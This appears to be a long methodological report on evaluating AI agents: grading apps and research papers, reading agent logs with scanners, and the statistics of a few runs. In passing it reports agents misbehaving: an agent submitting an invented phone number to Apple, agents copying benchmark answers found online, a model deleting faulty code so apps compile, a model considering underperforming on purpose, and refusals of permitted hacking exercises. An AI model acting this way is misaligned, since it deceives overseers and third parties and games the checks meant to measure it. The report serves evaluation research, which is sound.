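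Before sharing any results, the team surveyed twelve collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. Recording predictions in advance makes it harder for people to claim later that they had expected the result.

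Evaluators can keep the agent from finding the plan online by publishing only a cryptographic hash of it before the run. After the run, they can release the text so that anyone can check it against the hash.

After the run, evaluators should publish every intervention, including the ones they consider excusable. For each one, readers need to know when it happened, what the agent had already tried, exactly what the person wrote or did, and what the agent did next. The evaluators can then add their classification and the reason for it. A reader who disagrees with how they classified a crash, for example, can change the count without guessing what happened.

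## Judging the quality of the work

Apple approved the breathing app even though its sound switch didn't work and a screenshot was badly formatted. Approval shows only that the reviewers saw no reason to reject the app under Apple's guidelines. Anyone deciding whether an agent can do a developer's work also needs to know things like whether the app does what is described on its store page and whether another programmer could fix it. Evaluators can run automated tests or have experts, language models or users judge the app, but each method misses faults that another would catch.

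### Code that passes its tests

An automated test runs software and compares the result with what the test's author expected. Once written, the test takes almost no effort to repeat. But it checks only what its author thought of, which can leave out a lot, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers either accept ("merge") or send back.

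METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. A model with 34 percent of its changes accepted therefore had an adjusted score of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic grader's tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the grader.

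Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code. Others didn't fix the problem, a failure the tests were supposed to detect. Tests can also reject good work, but the maintainers found this in only one of the 27 problems they checked for it.

The comparison is hard on the agents because they had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to feedback. METR thinks better prompting might solve many of the code quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models. The study is strong evidence that maintainers' standards differ from those set by the tests, but weaker evidence of how often today's agents would fall short of the maintainers' standards.

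Some tests check an agent's code without running it. In *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), agents work on the iPhone app of the Chinese social network XiaoHongShu, which has about 500,000 lines of code. The tests check the text of each change without compiling or opening the app. This saves time and avoids the erratic behaviour of simulated phones. But such a test could pass the code for a sound switch even if the switch had no effect on the sound.

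### Benchmarks that build whole apps

Several benchmarks now require a complete app and check it automatically. *AppForge* (Ran, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models write 101 Android apps from written descriptions. Software compiled each app, installed it on a simulated phone, ran a set of tests and then fed it unexpected input to see if it crashed. The best model, GPT-5, wrote apps that passed every test in 18.8 percent of cases, after a chance to fix compilation errors. Across all the models, about half of the apps that passed still crashed at least once.

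These results are a year old and are weak evidence of what agents can build now, but the lesson about grading still applies. When Ran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 its compilation errors to fix, it usually deleted the faulty code. The share of its apps that compiled rose from 7 to 74 percent, while the share that passed every test stayed at 1 percent. An evaluator who checked only whether the apps compiled would have reported a large improvement.

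The tests can miss broken features, because each one carries out a few actions and then checks whether a certain element is on the screen. A test could detect that a sound switch is missing, but not that an existing switch has no effect.

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to test web apps built by AI models. The benchmark has descriptions of 100 web apps and 964 workflows, such as signing up, writing a post and commenting on it. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, opens each finished app in a browser, clicks through the workflows and judges whether each step worked. An app's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over 50 apps.

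Scores on Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench* have risen fast. GPT-5.3-Codex ranked first in the March 2026 paper with 61.8 percent. By 7 October, six models on the leaderboard had passed 90 percent.

| Model | Score | Model fees to build one app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the iPhone app | 57.6% | $8.69 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, the leader in March | 61.8% | $11.91 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 90.4% | $6.07 |
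| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.9% | $8.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader in October | 92.4% | $31.25 |

No model yet passes every test on every app. One of the easier tasks is a breathing exercise app, much like the one the CRUX agent built. Grading an app costs $10 to $20, according to Vals AI, which is more than it costs to build one with Claude Haiku 5.5.

A workflow passes if at least 90 percent of its steps succeed, and the average workflow has between ten and eleven steps. A ten-step workflow can therefore pass with one failed step, even if that failure is a sound switch that doesn't work. The rule makes sense for comparing models, because one grading mistake doesn't fail a whole workflow. An evaluator grading a single app should report every failed step.

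Tran and colleagues also leave out visual design, security and code quality, and they test only web apps. Google's Android Bench 2.0 covers phone apps. Its 30 tasks would take a developer days or weeks, and some involve building an app from scratch. It scores each task by how much the agent completed. This helps AI developers track progress on tasks their models still fail, but a high score doesn't mean an app is ready for the public.

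Among the 16 models that Tran and colleagues tested, those that opened their own apps in a browser more often while building them tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. This doesn't prove that the checking caused the higher scores, but telling an agent to try every control before it submits an app takes little effort and might improve the app.

### Research papers graded by rival authors

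Experts can grade work for which nobody knows how to write a test. In CRUX's research evaluation, the researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers graded the agents' attempts at the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows the original study without seeing it. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months thinking about the question.

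The usual alternative is anonymous peer review, which Kirgis and colleagues considered too erratic. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted.

The first question in the shadow evaluation was whether an agent could find a way to break a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's internal weights. For the second, the agent had to design an alarm for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made such a model less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting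 at a promising approach, and helped to decide how much computing each would need.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 for model fees, credit for renting graphics processors, and full web access. It could ask for feedback from three outside AI reviewing tools and from a separate agent that was given only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The researchers then graded the papers as they would conference submissions.

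| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The written reviews show that experts can catch flaws in an experiment's design. The personas agent had trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait by counting words typical of it in the model's output. The reviewer pointed out that this was potentially circular. A program could have confirmed that the experiment ran and that the numbers were correct, and still missed the problem.

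Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no warning signal could work after a few had failed. He called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He also recognised the agent's proposed alarm as either an existing method or part of one. He asked why the agent had compared its alarm with its own imitation of a rival method when the original code was public.

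The reviews included some praise. The authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, and the agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own first approaches. The personas agent also found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not cause the much wider misbehavior that training on the answers themselves can cause. Its reviewer considered this finding significant.

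After reading the agents' logs, Kirgis and colleagues attributed the rejections to five recurring failures.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | Both agents drew conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | They answered criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims |
| Too little backtracking | The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again |
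| Poor awareness of resources | One agent declared its paper complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it |
| Drifting from instructions | The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five |

These labels involve some interpretation. The paper's coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become fixed on their first conclusions. The set-up may also have contributed, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure, so a negative result was one of the few ways to finish.

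The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol under the same limits on time and model fees. Like the first agent, this one ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, using up the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It improved on the first agent in one respect by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted over time or between sources, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Kirgis and colleagues report no grade from the paper's authors for this attempt, so the comparison is based on the team's own assessment.

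### Could the authors have been unfair?

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The personas review contains a side comment, marked as unsuitable for a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A reviewer who had never seen the human paper couldn't have made that complaint.

The graders were also coauthors of the evaluation, and one member of the core CRUX team was an author of the TabPFN paper. Some of the core team are known for arguing that AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon, and a failure by the agents fits that view. They acknowledge this in the paper and in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations.

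Other reviewers would probably also have rejected the two papers. Both exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. The AI reviewers, which had no paper of their own to defend, raised many of the same objections, though they usually gave a milder verdict of "Weak Reject".

Bias would matter much more for a borderline paper, where the grade might depend on whether the reviewer likes the agent's method. For such a paper, evaluators should add reviewers who know the field, haven't worked on the question and don't know who wrote each paper. Those reviewers should also grade some human papers as a baseline. METR's maintainers rejected 32 percent of the human-written changes they saw, all of which their projects had once accepted. Without that baseline, METR would have blamed the agents for every rejection. Kirgis and colleagues had no such baseline,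 but they didn't need one with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

The greatest drawback of expert grading is that a careful review takes a specialist days, which is why the team studied only two papers. Any competent iPhone developer could review a breathing app, probably in a few hours.

### Language models as judges

A language model can grade work in minutes, so evaluators often use one in place of an expert, as in GDPval-AA, the model-graded version of OpenAI's GDPval. METR found a gap between automatic scores and maintainers' decisions, and suspects that GDPval-AA has a similar one. Readers should therefore check who graded a GDPval result before treating it as an expert's opinion.

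Some models are much better substitutes for human reviewers than others. Tran and colleagues had people and models judge the same 1,401 steps in 18 web apps. Each pair of human reviewers agreed on 89 to 94 percent of the steps they both judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the humans 86 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 only 36 percent. Since each verdict was either pass or fail, reversing all of GPT-5.2's verdicts would have raised its agreement to 64 percent. GPT-5.2 was much cheaper, at 9 cents per workflow compared with $1.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed with the humans about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did.

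Even 86 percent agreement can be misleading. Suppose an app has 100 controls and 95 of them work. A judge that passes everything agrees with a careful human on 95 percent of the controls but misses all five faults. As agents improve and faults become rarer, overall agreement becomes a less informative measure of a judge. The share of real faults the judge found and the number of false ones it reported are more useful.

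A judge may also be more accurate for some models than for others. CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents* describes a small independent project in which 13 models had to win the trust of characters in a text-based game world. Two of its four measures depended on a language model that classified the dialogue. This classifier agreed with a second judge on 85 percent of verdicts for one model, but on only 22 percent for another. When the researchers removed those two measures, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to the same model family as the classifier, moved the furthest, falling from third place to ninth. DeepSeek R1 rose from seventh to second.

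The ranking without the classifier isn't necessarily right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes first in it despite achieving its goal in only 24 percent of its runs, while GPT-5.4, in fifth place, did so in 68 percent. Removing two measures also removes any real differences they captured, and the scores of the top eight models were too close to rank with confidence. It is safer to conclude, as CrucibleBench recommends, that a judge's accuracy should be checked separately for each model it grades. Tran and colleagues report a single figure for their judge across apps by three models, so readers can't tell whether a Claude judge grades apps built by Claude more leniently.

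In the shadow evaluation, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended accepting a paper, and it noticed many of the faults the experts later raised. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewer can recognise a good one or rejects everything. Evaluators could find out by giving it a strong human-written paper.

The other problem arose because the agents could consult several judges. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, while the rest were far more critical. Both agents gave the Stanford tool's verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent can use any feedback while it works, but the evaluators should choose the judge that decides its grade.

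### What users notice

Users do things that testers didn't plan for and use devices that testers don't own. For example, strangers complained that Carlini's compiler couldn't compile "hello world", and journalists talked Anthropic's shop agent into giving away its stock. Such help requires little from the evaluators, but it usually comes after release, when users have already suffered from the faults.

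Users also don't reliably report flaws. Someone who finds that the sound switch in a breathing app does nothing may delete the app without reporting the problem. Few users could tell whether its privacy policy is true, and none can see whether its code is badly written. Download counts and star ratings depend on price and publicity as well as quality.

Evaluators can get most of the benefit before the agent submits the app by asking a few people outside the team to try it on their own phones. They should give the testers a goal, such as finishing a five-minute exercise with sound, but no instructions. Someone should watch the testers, because people often work around a fault without mentioning it.

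### A grading guide for a simple app

The guide below is for judging an app like the CRUX agent's, using evidence that doesn't depend on Apple's approval or the agent's own account of its work.

| Criterion | What counts as evidence | Acceptable | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | A person lists every control and what it should change, then tries each one on a real iPhone | Everything on the list works, including after the phone has been locked | The app crashes, or nobody can finish an exercise |
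| Listing accuracy | A person compares every sentence and screenshot on the store page with the installed app | The page is readable and matches the app | The page advertises a feature the app doesn't have |
| Privacy statement | A programmer reads the code, records the app's network traffic during use and compares both with the policy | The app collects and sends only what the policy describes | The app sends out data the policy doesn't mention |
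| Accessibility | A person completes an exercise using VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, without looking at the screen, and another with the largest text size | Both exercises can be started, followed and stopped | Controls have no spoken labels, or the exercise works only by sight |
| Maintainability | A programmer from outside the team builds the app from a fresh copy of the code and adds a new breathing pattern | The new pattern works, nothing else breaks, and the programmer would accept the code | The app won't build, or a small change means rewriting much of it |

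The first row puts the list before the test because a tester who simply explores the app may see the switch move and assume it works. If the list includes "the sound stops", the tester has to listen.

One fault can belong in two rows. The fault in the CRUX app's switch is a minor fault of function if the switch controls background music. But if it controls sounds that tell people when to breathe in and out, the fault may also be a serious one of accessibility, because someone who can't see the screen couldn't follow the exercise. The malformed screenshot is a minor listing fault as long as people can still read it and it shows the real app. Neither defect is evidence about privacy or maintainability, which need separate checks. The privacy policy the agent published is evidence only that a policy exists.

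Two people should grade the app separately and record where they disagree. A model can do the routine work of trying every control, provided the evaluators test the model first. They could break five controls in a copy of the app and count how many the model finds. If it finds only two, a report of no faults from it is weak evidence that the app works.

The same people should also grade two or three open-source breathing apps written by humans, without knowing which app is the agent's. Human developers also publish apps with switches that do nothing. If the graders find similar faults in the human apps, the agent's app may be no worse than those already in the store. If they find none, that is good evidence that the agent's work is worse than what people produce.

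## Reading the logs

The CRUX team learned from the log that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number and had found a cheaper way to check for Apple's reply. Neither is visible in the finished app or on the App Store. Evaluators can count hundreds of outcomes from a benchmark, but the app task produced only one, so most of its evidence is in the log.

### What a log holds

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts, including its instructions and tools. The execution is the agent's reasoning text, its actions, and the results and error messages that come back. The outputs are the finished work and the grader's decision. A reader investigating the phone number needs the inputs to see that the team hadn't supplied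 one, and the execution to see what the agent typed.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading the logs matters even when the agent succeeds, as it did in publishing the app. They say an evaluation is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a shortcut may not be repeated if conditions change slightly. Some behaviour also can't be seen in the result. In one test they cite, OpenAI's o3 model considered doing badly on purpose before it answered honestly, and its answer was the same as that of a model that had never considered it.

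### From a question to a search

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding specific behaviours in logs. Evaluators choose a question, prepare the logs, read some of them, define the behaviour they are looking for, search for it automatically, check the search against human judgement, and report the results. Dubois and colleagues used the method to investigate why models were doing unexpectedly badly at hacking exercises, and found that the models often refused to try. Evaluators can use the same steps to check whether the agent in the app task submitted information it had made up.

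How much evidence evaluators need depends on the question. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent invented facts. The search should flag too much rather than too little, because a reader can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed case stays hidden. To show that inventing facts helps agents get apps approved, evaluators would need many runs and a search that rarely raised false alarms or missed cases.

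To prepare the logs, evaluators collect them in a searchable database and remove private data. For this question, they also need to include everything the agent was told, because a fact is invented only if the agent had no source for it. Kirgis and colleagues warn that instructions may come separately from the task, the scaffold and the model provider. The CRUX agent also kept memory files and passed some work to subagents. If the evaluators left out a memory file that contained the team's address, a correct address would look invented.

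Next, someone reads part of the log without automated help. In the app task, about 97 percent of the spending was on waiting for Apple, so a random sample would consist mostly of status checks. A better approach would be to read the entire log of the 45 minutes of building and submitting, then sample entries from the wait around errors and messages to the team.

Simple word searches can help at this stage. Searching for "placeholder" or "555", which is common in fictional American phone numbers, might turn up an invented value. But Dubois and colleagues found that searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed many refusals, because models refused in many different ways.

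### Defining and finding an invented fact

The early reading helps evaluators write a definition that two people would apply in the same way. One for the app task might use these labels:

| Label | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | The team gave the agent the fact | The address of the agent's email account |
| Derived | The agent could work it out from something in the log | "The app collects no data", after a check of the code |
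| Invented and declared | The agent made it up but told the team or the recipient | A dummy phone number, marked as one |
| Invented and submitted as fact | The log contains no source, and the agent sent it without comment | The phone number Apple received |
| Unclear | None of the above fits | A claim in the store description that the exercises reduce stress |

The last example is difficult because the agent was supposed to write the description itself. Evaluators could decide to count only claims that a reader would take as factual. They may also have to revise the labels as they read. Dubois and colleagues had to widen their definition of an indirect refusal when they noticed that some models gave up by claiming the task was impossible.

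Dubois and colleagues call an automated search a scanner. It can be an ordinary program that looks for fixed patterns, or a language model that reads the text and applies the definition. For the app task, a program could list every value the agent submitted, and a model could then look for the source of each one.

The scanner should have to quote the passage it relies on, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the log. They can also overlook details in the middle of a long text, so Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting long logs into pieces. But the team might have supplied a fact days before the agent used it, so the scanner would need the full list of supplied facts with every piece. The instructions must also make clear that the scanner's job is to classify what another agent did, because some of Dubois and colleagues' scanners carried on with the hacking exercise instead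 of grading it.

### Checking the search against people

Evaluators need to know a scanner's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and its recall, the share of real cases that it flags. Dubois and colleagues compared their refusal scanner with human labels on 400 samples. It scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The result is impressive, but the problem is fairly easy because refusals are usually easy to recognise. The researchers also labelled the samples themselves and adjusted the definition of a refusal after seeing the results. Kirgis and colleagues recommend a stricter test on logs not used to develop the scanner.

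People who check only the passages the scanner flagged can estimate its precision but not its recall. To estimate recall, they also have to read a sample of the passages it didn't flag, and even that reveals little if the whole run contains only one or two invented facts.

Evaluators can get around this by creating test cases. They could copy the log, delete the source of 20 facts the team had supplied so that true answers look invented, and count how many of those answers the scanner flags. This may overestimate the share of real cases the scanner would catch, because artificial cases can be easier to find.

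### Estimating what nobody found

If a search finds 80 percent of invented facts and a log contains 20, the search will miss 4 on average. The chance that it finds all 20 is about 1 percent.

A search may find no invented facts even when the log contains some. If there is one, the same search has a 20 percent chance of missing it. The chance of missing all of them falls to 4 percent if there are two and 0.8 percent if there are three. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the log doesn't contain many invented facts, but weak evidence that it contains none. These figures assume that misses are independent, which isn't true if, for example, the scanner can't recognise invented addresses and so misses every one.

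A second reader can help estimate how much both readers have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and then checking how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose one reader finds 8 invented facts, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's 8. If that reader also found half of all the invented facts, there are 12 in total. Together the two readers found 10, so about 2 remain.

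The general formula is the product of the two readers' counts divided by the overlap, which here gives 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of 3 would have given 16, and an overlap of 0 gives no estimate.

The method also fails if the readers tend to miss the same inventions. If there are 10 obvious inventions that everyone finds and 10 subtle ones that each reader has a one in five chance of spotting, each reader will find about 12, with 10 or 11 in common. The formula will then estimate the total at about 14 instead of 20. Two scanners built on the same model, or two people using the same list of keywords, are likely to have this problem.

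False alarms can instead make the estimate too high. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers, and later discovered that a team at Amazon had done the same. Kirgis and colleagues had flagged 25 of the 50 tasks and Amazon 24, with 20 in common. The formula gives a total of 30 faulty tasks, one more than the 29 that at least one team had flagged. But if the nine tasks flagged by only one team were false alarms, the total would be 20. The teams would have to settle those disagreements before using the formula.

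Two models can flag the same problem and both be wrong. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared at least six false alarms when judged against Kirgis and colleagues' list.

A report on the app task should state both what the search found and how good the search was. With invented numbers, it might read: "We checked 40 facts that the agent submitted and found one it had made up. In a test on 20 artificial cases, our search found 16." The evaluators should also publish their definitions and the scanner's instructions, so that readers can see what they counted.

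### What reading thousands of logs has revealed

The leaderboard study used automated reading on a much larger scale. Kapoor and colleagues collected logs from 21,730 runs, totaling 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They used language models to search logs from four of the nine benchmarks, and their main analysis covered 1,634 runs, about one in 13.

Agents found a benchmark's official answers in eight cases, either on the Hugging Face platform or in research papers online. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they had found a benchmark for AI systems, then copied the answers. In flight-booking tasks, agents paid with the wrong credit card. On two of the benchmarks, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60 percent of failed tasks.

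Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which tests precision. They didn't measure recall, so there may have been more than eight cases of copied answers. They also found that agents that checked their own work were 13 to 87 percent more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may not be the cause, because work on easy tasks may also be easier to check.

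On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but Kirgis and colleagues found from the logs that simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules.

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that models solved five times out of five rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, so the models must have averaged only about 1.6 percent on the removed tasks. The team had begun its search for faults with tasks that almost every agent failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise the average. The specific faults they found, such as customer names that didn't match the database, are better evidence that the benchmark was unfair.

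### Tools, and a trial on CRUX's research logs

Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research group Transluce. The user describes a behaviour in plain language, and language models search thousands of logs for it. Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout, an open-source library for building and running scanners and comparing their results with human labels.

Such tools can find individual events, but someone still has to work out how the events fit together in a run that lasts for days. In October 2026, researchers at AISI and Meridian Labs released a tool for this. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool puts an agent's activities, costs, subagents and messages from people on one timeline, with links back to the log. The tool is built on Inspect Scout and can read OpenClaw's logs.

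One log analysis examined a TabPFN run from CRUX's research evaluation. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89 percent of them from subagents. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the main agent's 580 outputs by type of research activity and classified only two as forming a hypothesis. About three quarters of the tokens were used for writing and reviewing the paper, and only about 22,000 for thinking of solutions. This fits the CRUX team's own conclusion that the agents produced thorough negative results but few new ideas.

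The labels are less certain than the timeline makes them look. The model labelled every output five times and gave the same label all five times for 82 percent of them, but it could have repeated the same mistake, and nobody compared its labels with human ones. Each output also received only one main label, so a brief hypothesis in a long message about debugging would not be labelled. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the activity was absent. They also say Opus 4.7 did the research, but it was Opus 4.8 according to the published evaluation, so they may have analysed a different attempt.

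One of their checks is closely related to the question about made-up information. They searched three public databases for the references in the agent's paper and the human researchers' paper.

| | Agent's paper | Human paper |
|---|---|---|
| References | 46 | 69 |
| Confirmed | 20 | 60 |
| Title matched only | 8 | 5 |
| Not confirmed | 18 | 4 |

A real reference may be missing from these databases, so this check doesn't prove that the agent invented any of the 18. But it shows a reader which ones to look up first. It is also more reliable than asking a model whether a reference looks genuine, because it compares the agent's claim with an outside record.

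### Too much text, and reasoning that may mislead

The logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. One person reading full-time would need around two and a half years to read 100 million tokens, which is about 75 million words. Evaluators therefore rely on searches and samples, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis is guaranteed to find everything important.

Using language models to read the logs brings back the problem of unreliable graders. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out a task with thousands of steps, which seems right. They also argue that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs, but give no measurements to support this. Which is worth more depends on the question, since reading one log closely can't show how often an agent would succeed.

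A log can also be incomplete. Transect found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, but could not determine the purpose of 558 of them. Some commands and direct messages were missing from its analysis. Before the run, evaluators should test whether the log records the events they expect to ask about.

An agent's reasoning text can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but it isn't a reliable account of why the agent acted. Dubois and colleagues cite 2023 research by Miles Turpin and others on models whose written explanations did not reflect what had influenced their answers. If an agent writes "I'll use a placeholder for now", it may intend to replace the placeholder later, or the sentence may have little to do with what the agent does next.

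Evaluators can avoid some of this difficulty by separating what an agent did from why it did it. The inputs and the submitted form are enough to show that the CRUX agent invented a number, but showing that it meant to deceive Apple would take more evidence than its reasoning text.

### Publishing the logs

Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of the app task, so anyone who doubts their account can look at the form, recount the interventions or search for something the team never considered. Other researchers can also put shared data to new uses. For example, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) studies how dependable agent rankings are, using data from the leaderboard, which has grown to 29,923 runs of 54 models. It uses the scores rather than the text of the logs, so evaluators who can't publish their logs can still help others by publishing detailed results.

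Logs may contain passwords, emails, screenshots of private accounts and messages from people who never agreed to appear in them. Companies may worry that logs will reveal trade secrets or that future models will learn a test's answers from them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing identifying details and letting independent researchers see sensitive logs under restrictions. Evaluators should also disable every password and key the agent used, in case they miss a copy in the logs.

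Removing private data from the logs can destroy evidence. If the CRUX team had blacked out every phone number, nobody else could have confirmed that the one sent to Apple was fictional. A note such as "number from a range reserved for fiction, not supplied by the team" would keep the relevant information without printing the number. For a real person's number, the note could say whether the team had supplied it.

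Even with complete logs, others can't repeat a live run exactly. Rerunning only the analysis can also change the result, because the language model that scans the logs may label the same passage differently the second time. Evaluators should therefore save the original labels along with the logs.

Readers also can't answer every question about the run from the log. For example, it contains nothing about what Apple's reviewers did with the phone number, because that happened inside Apple.

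## What one run or a few runs can prove

The CRUX team drew its conclusions from a single full run. In the launch essay, Kapoor and colleagues concede that "it is easy to dismiss these as unscientific", because each open-world evaluation has a sample size of one and nobody can reproduce it exactly. How much this matters depends on which of three claims a reader has in mind:

- An agent can publish a simple app.
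- An agent usually succeeds when it tries.
- One agent is better at it than another.

One valid success is enough to show that an agent can publish an app. But a single run provides almost no evidence about how often agents succeed or which agent succeeds more often.

### Why one success can be enough

A single run can show that an agent is able to do a task or that it has a particular weakness. When journalists talked Anthropic's shop agent into giving away its stock, one success was enough to show that the agent could be manipulated in this way.

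A critic of the claim that agents can publish apps should therefore check whether the agent's app is really in the store, whether a person did the hard part, and whether the agent copied someone else's finished work. More runs would not answer these questions. If a person had written the privacy policy in the CRUX run and in nine repeats, the ten runs would still not show that an agent could write one.

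Hidden failures don't undermine a claim that a system can do a task, but they make it impossible to work out a success rate. Kirgis and colleagues describe how the developers of AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers, entered three of its papers for blind review at a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Three papers are too few to give a reliable success rate, but reporting one success in three gives a very different impression from saying only "our system's paper passed peer review".

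### A success sets a minimum

"Upper-bound elicitation", the CRUX term for finding the best an agent can do, describes the method's aim well but can mislead readers about its results. The app run shows that Claude Opus 4.6 can publish a simple app with five interventions, which is a lower bound on what it could do with the ideal scaffold, instructions and budget. The same model might have published a much harder app, or needed less help in a scaffold built for Apple's forms.

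A failed run doesn't prove that the agent can't do the task, because it may have failed through bad luck, poor instructions or a fault in its scaffold. CRUX titled the post about its research evaluation *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which is a strong claim to base on two graded papers. Before the runs, the team's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30 percent for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate had been right for each paper separately, both would still have failed about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent). The two failures alone therefore give the collaborators little reason to change their estimate.

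How the papers failed is better evidence. They weren't close to acceptance, and Kirgis and colleagues found similar faults in all five of their runs: two pilots without extended reasoning, the two main runs, and one with a different model and scaffold. The cause probably wasn't bad luck. A better scaffold or a newer model might still succeed, and the team claims only "early evidence". They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

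### Success rates from a handful of runs

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of success rates that are reasonably plausible given a result. By convention, its lower limit is the success rate at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5 percent of the time, or one time in 40. For one success in one run, that rate is 2.5 percent, so the interval runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. If all *n* runs succeed, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/*n*).

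| Result | Success rates still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 run | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 successes in 3 runs | 29% to 100% |
| 10 successes in 10 runs | 69% to 100% |
| 1 success in 3 runs | 1% to 91% |
| No success in 3 runs | 0% to 63% |
| No success in 10 runs | 0% to 26% |

The last two rows use a one-sided limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on the upper side because a success rate can't be below zero.

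Ten successes in a row don't prove that an agent is dependable. An agent that fails three times in ten would still succeed every time in about one of every 35 sets of ten runs. It would take 36 successes without a failure to raise the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate to 90 percent. Likewise, three failures don't prove that an agent can't do the job, because it might still succeed more often than not.

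The CRUX team's two dry runs stopped before submission, so they don't change the first row of the table. They add some evidence about the earlier steps, such as building the app and fetching certificates, but the team fixed faults in the scaffold before the main run, so the three runs weren't repeats of one another.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose one agent publishes its app in three out of three runs and another in one out of three. This is weak evidence that the first agent is better. Together, the agents had four successes in six runs. If they were equally good, all 15 ways of distributing those successes among the six runs would be equally likely. The first agent succeeds every time in three of them, and the second does in another three. A gap this large would therefore appear by chance in 6 cases out of 15, or 40 percent of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and the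 result is usually written *p* = 0.4.

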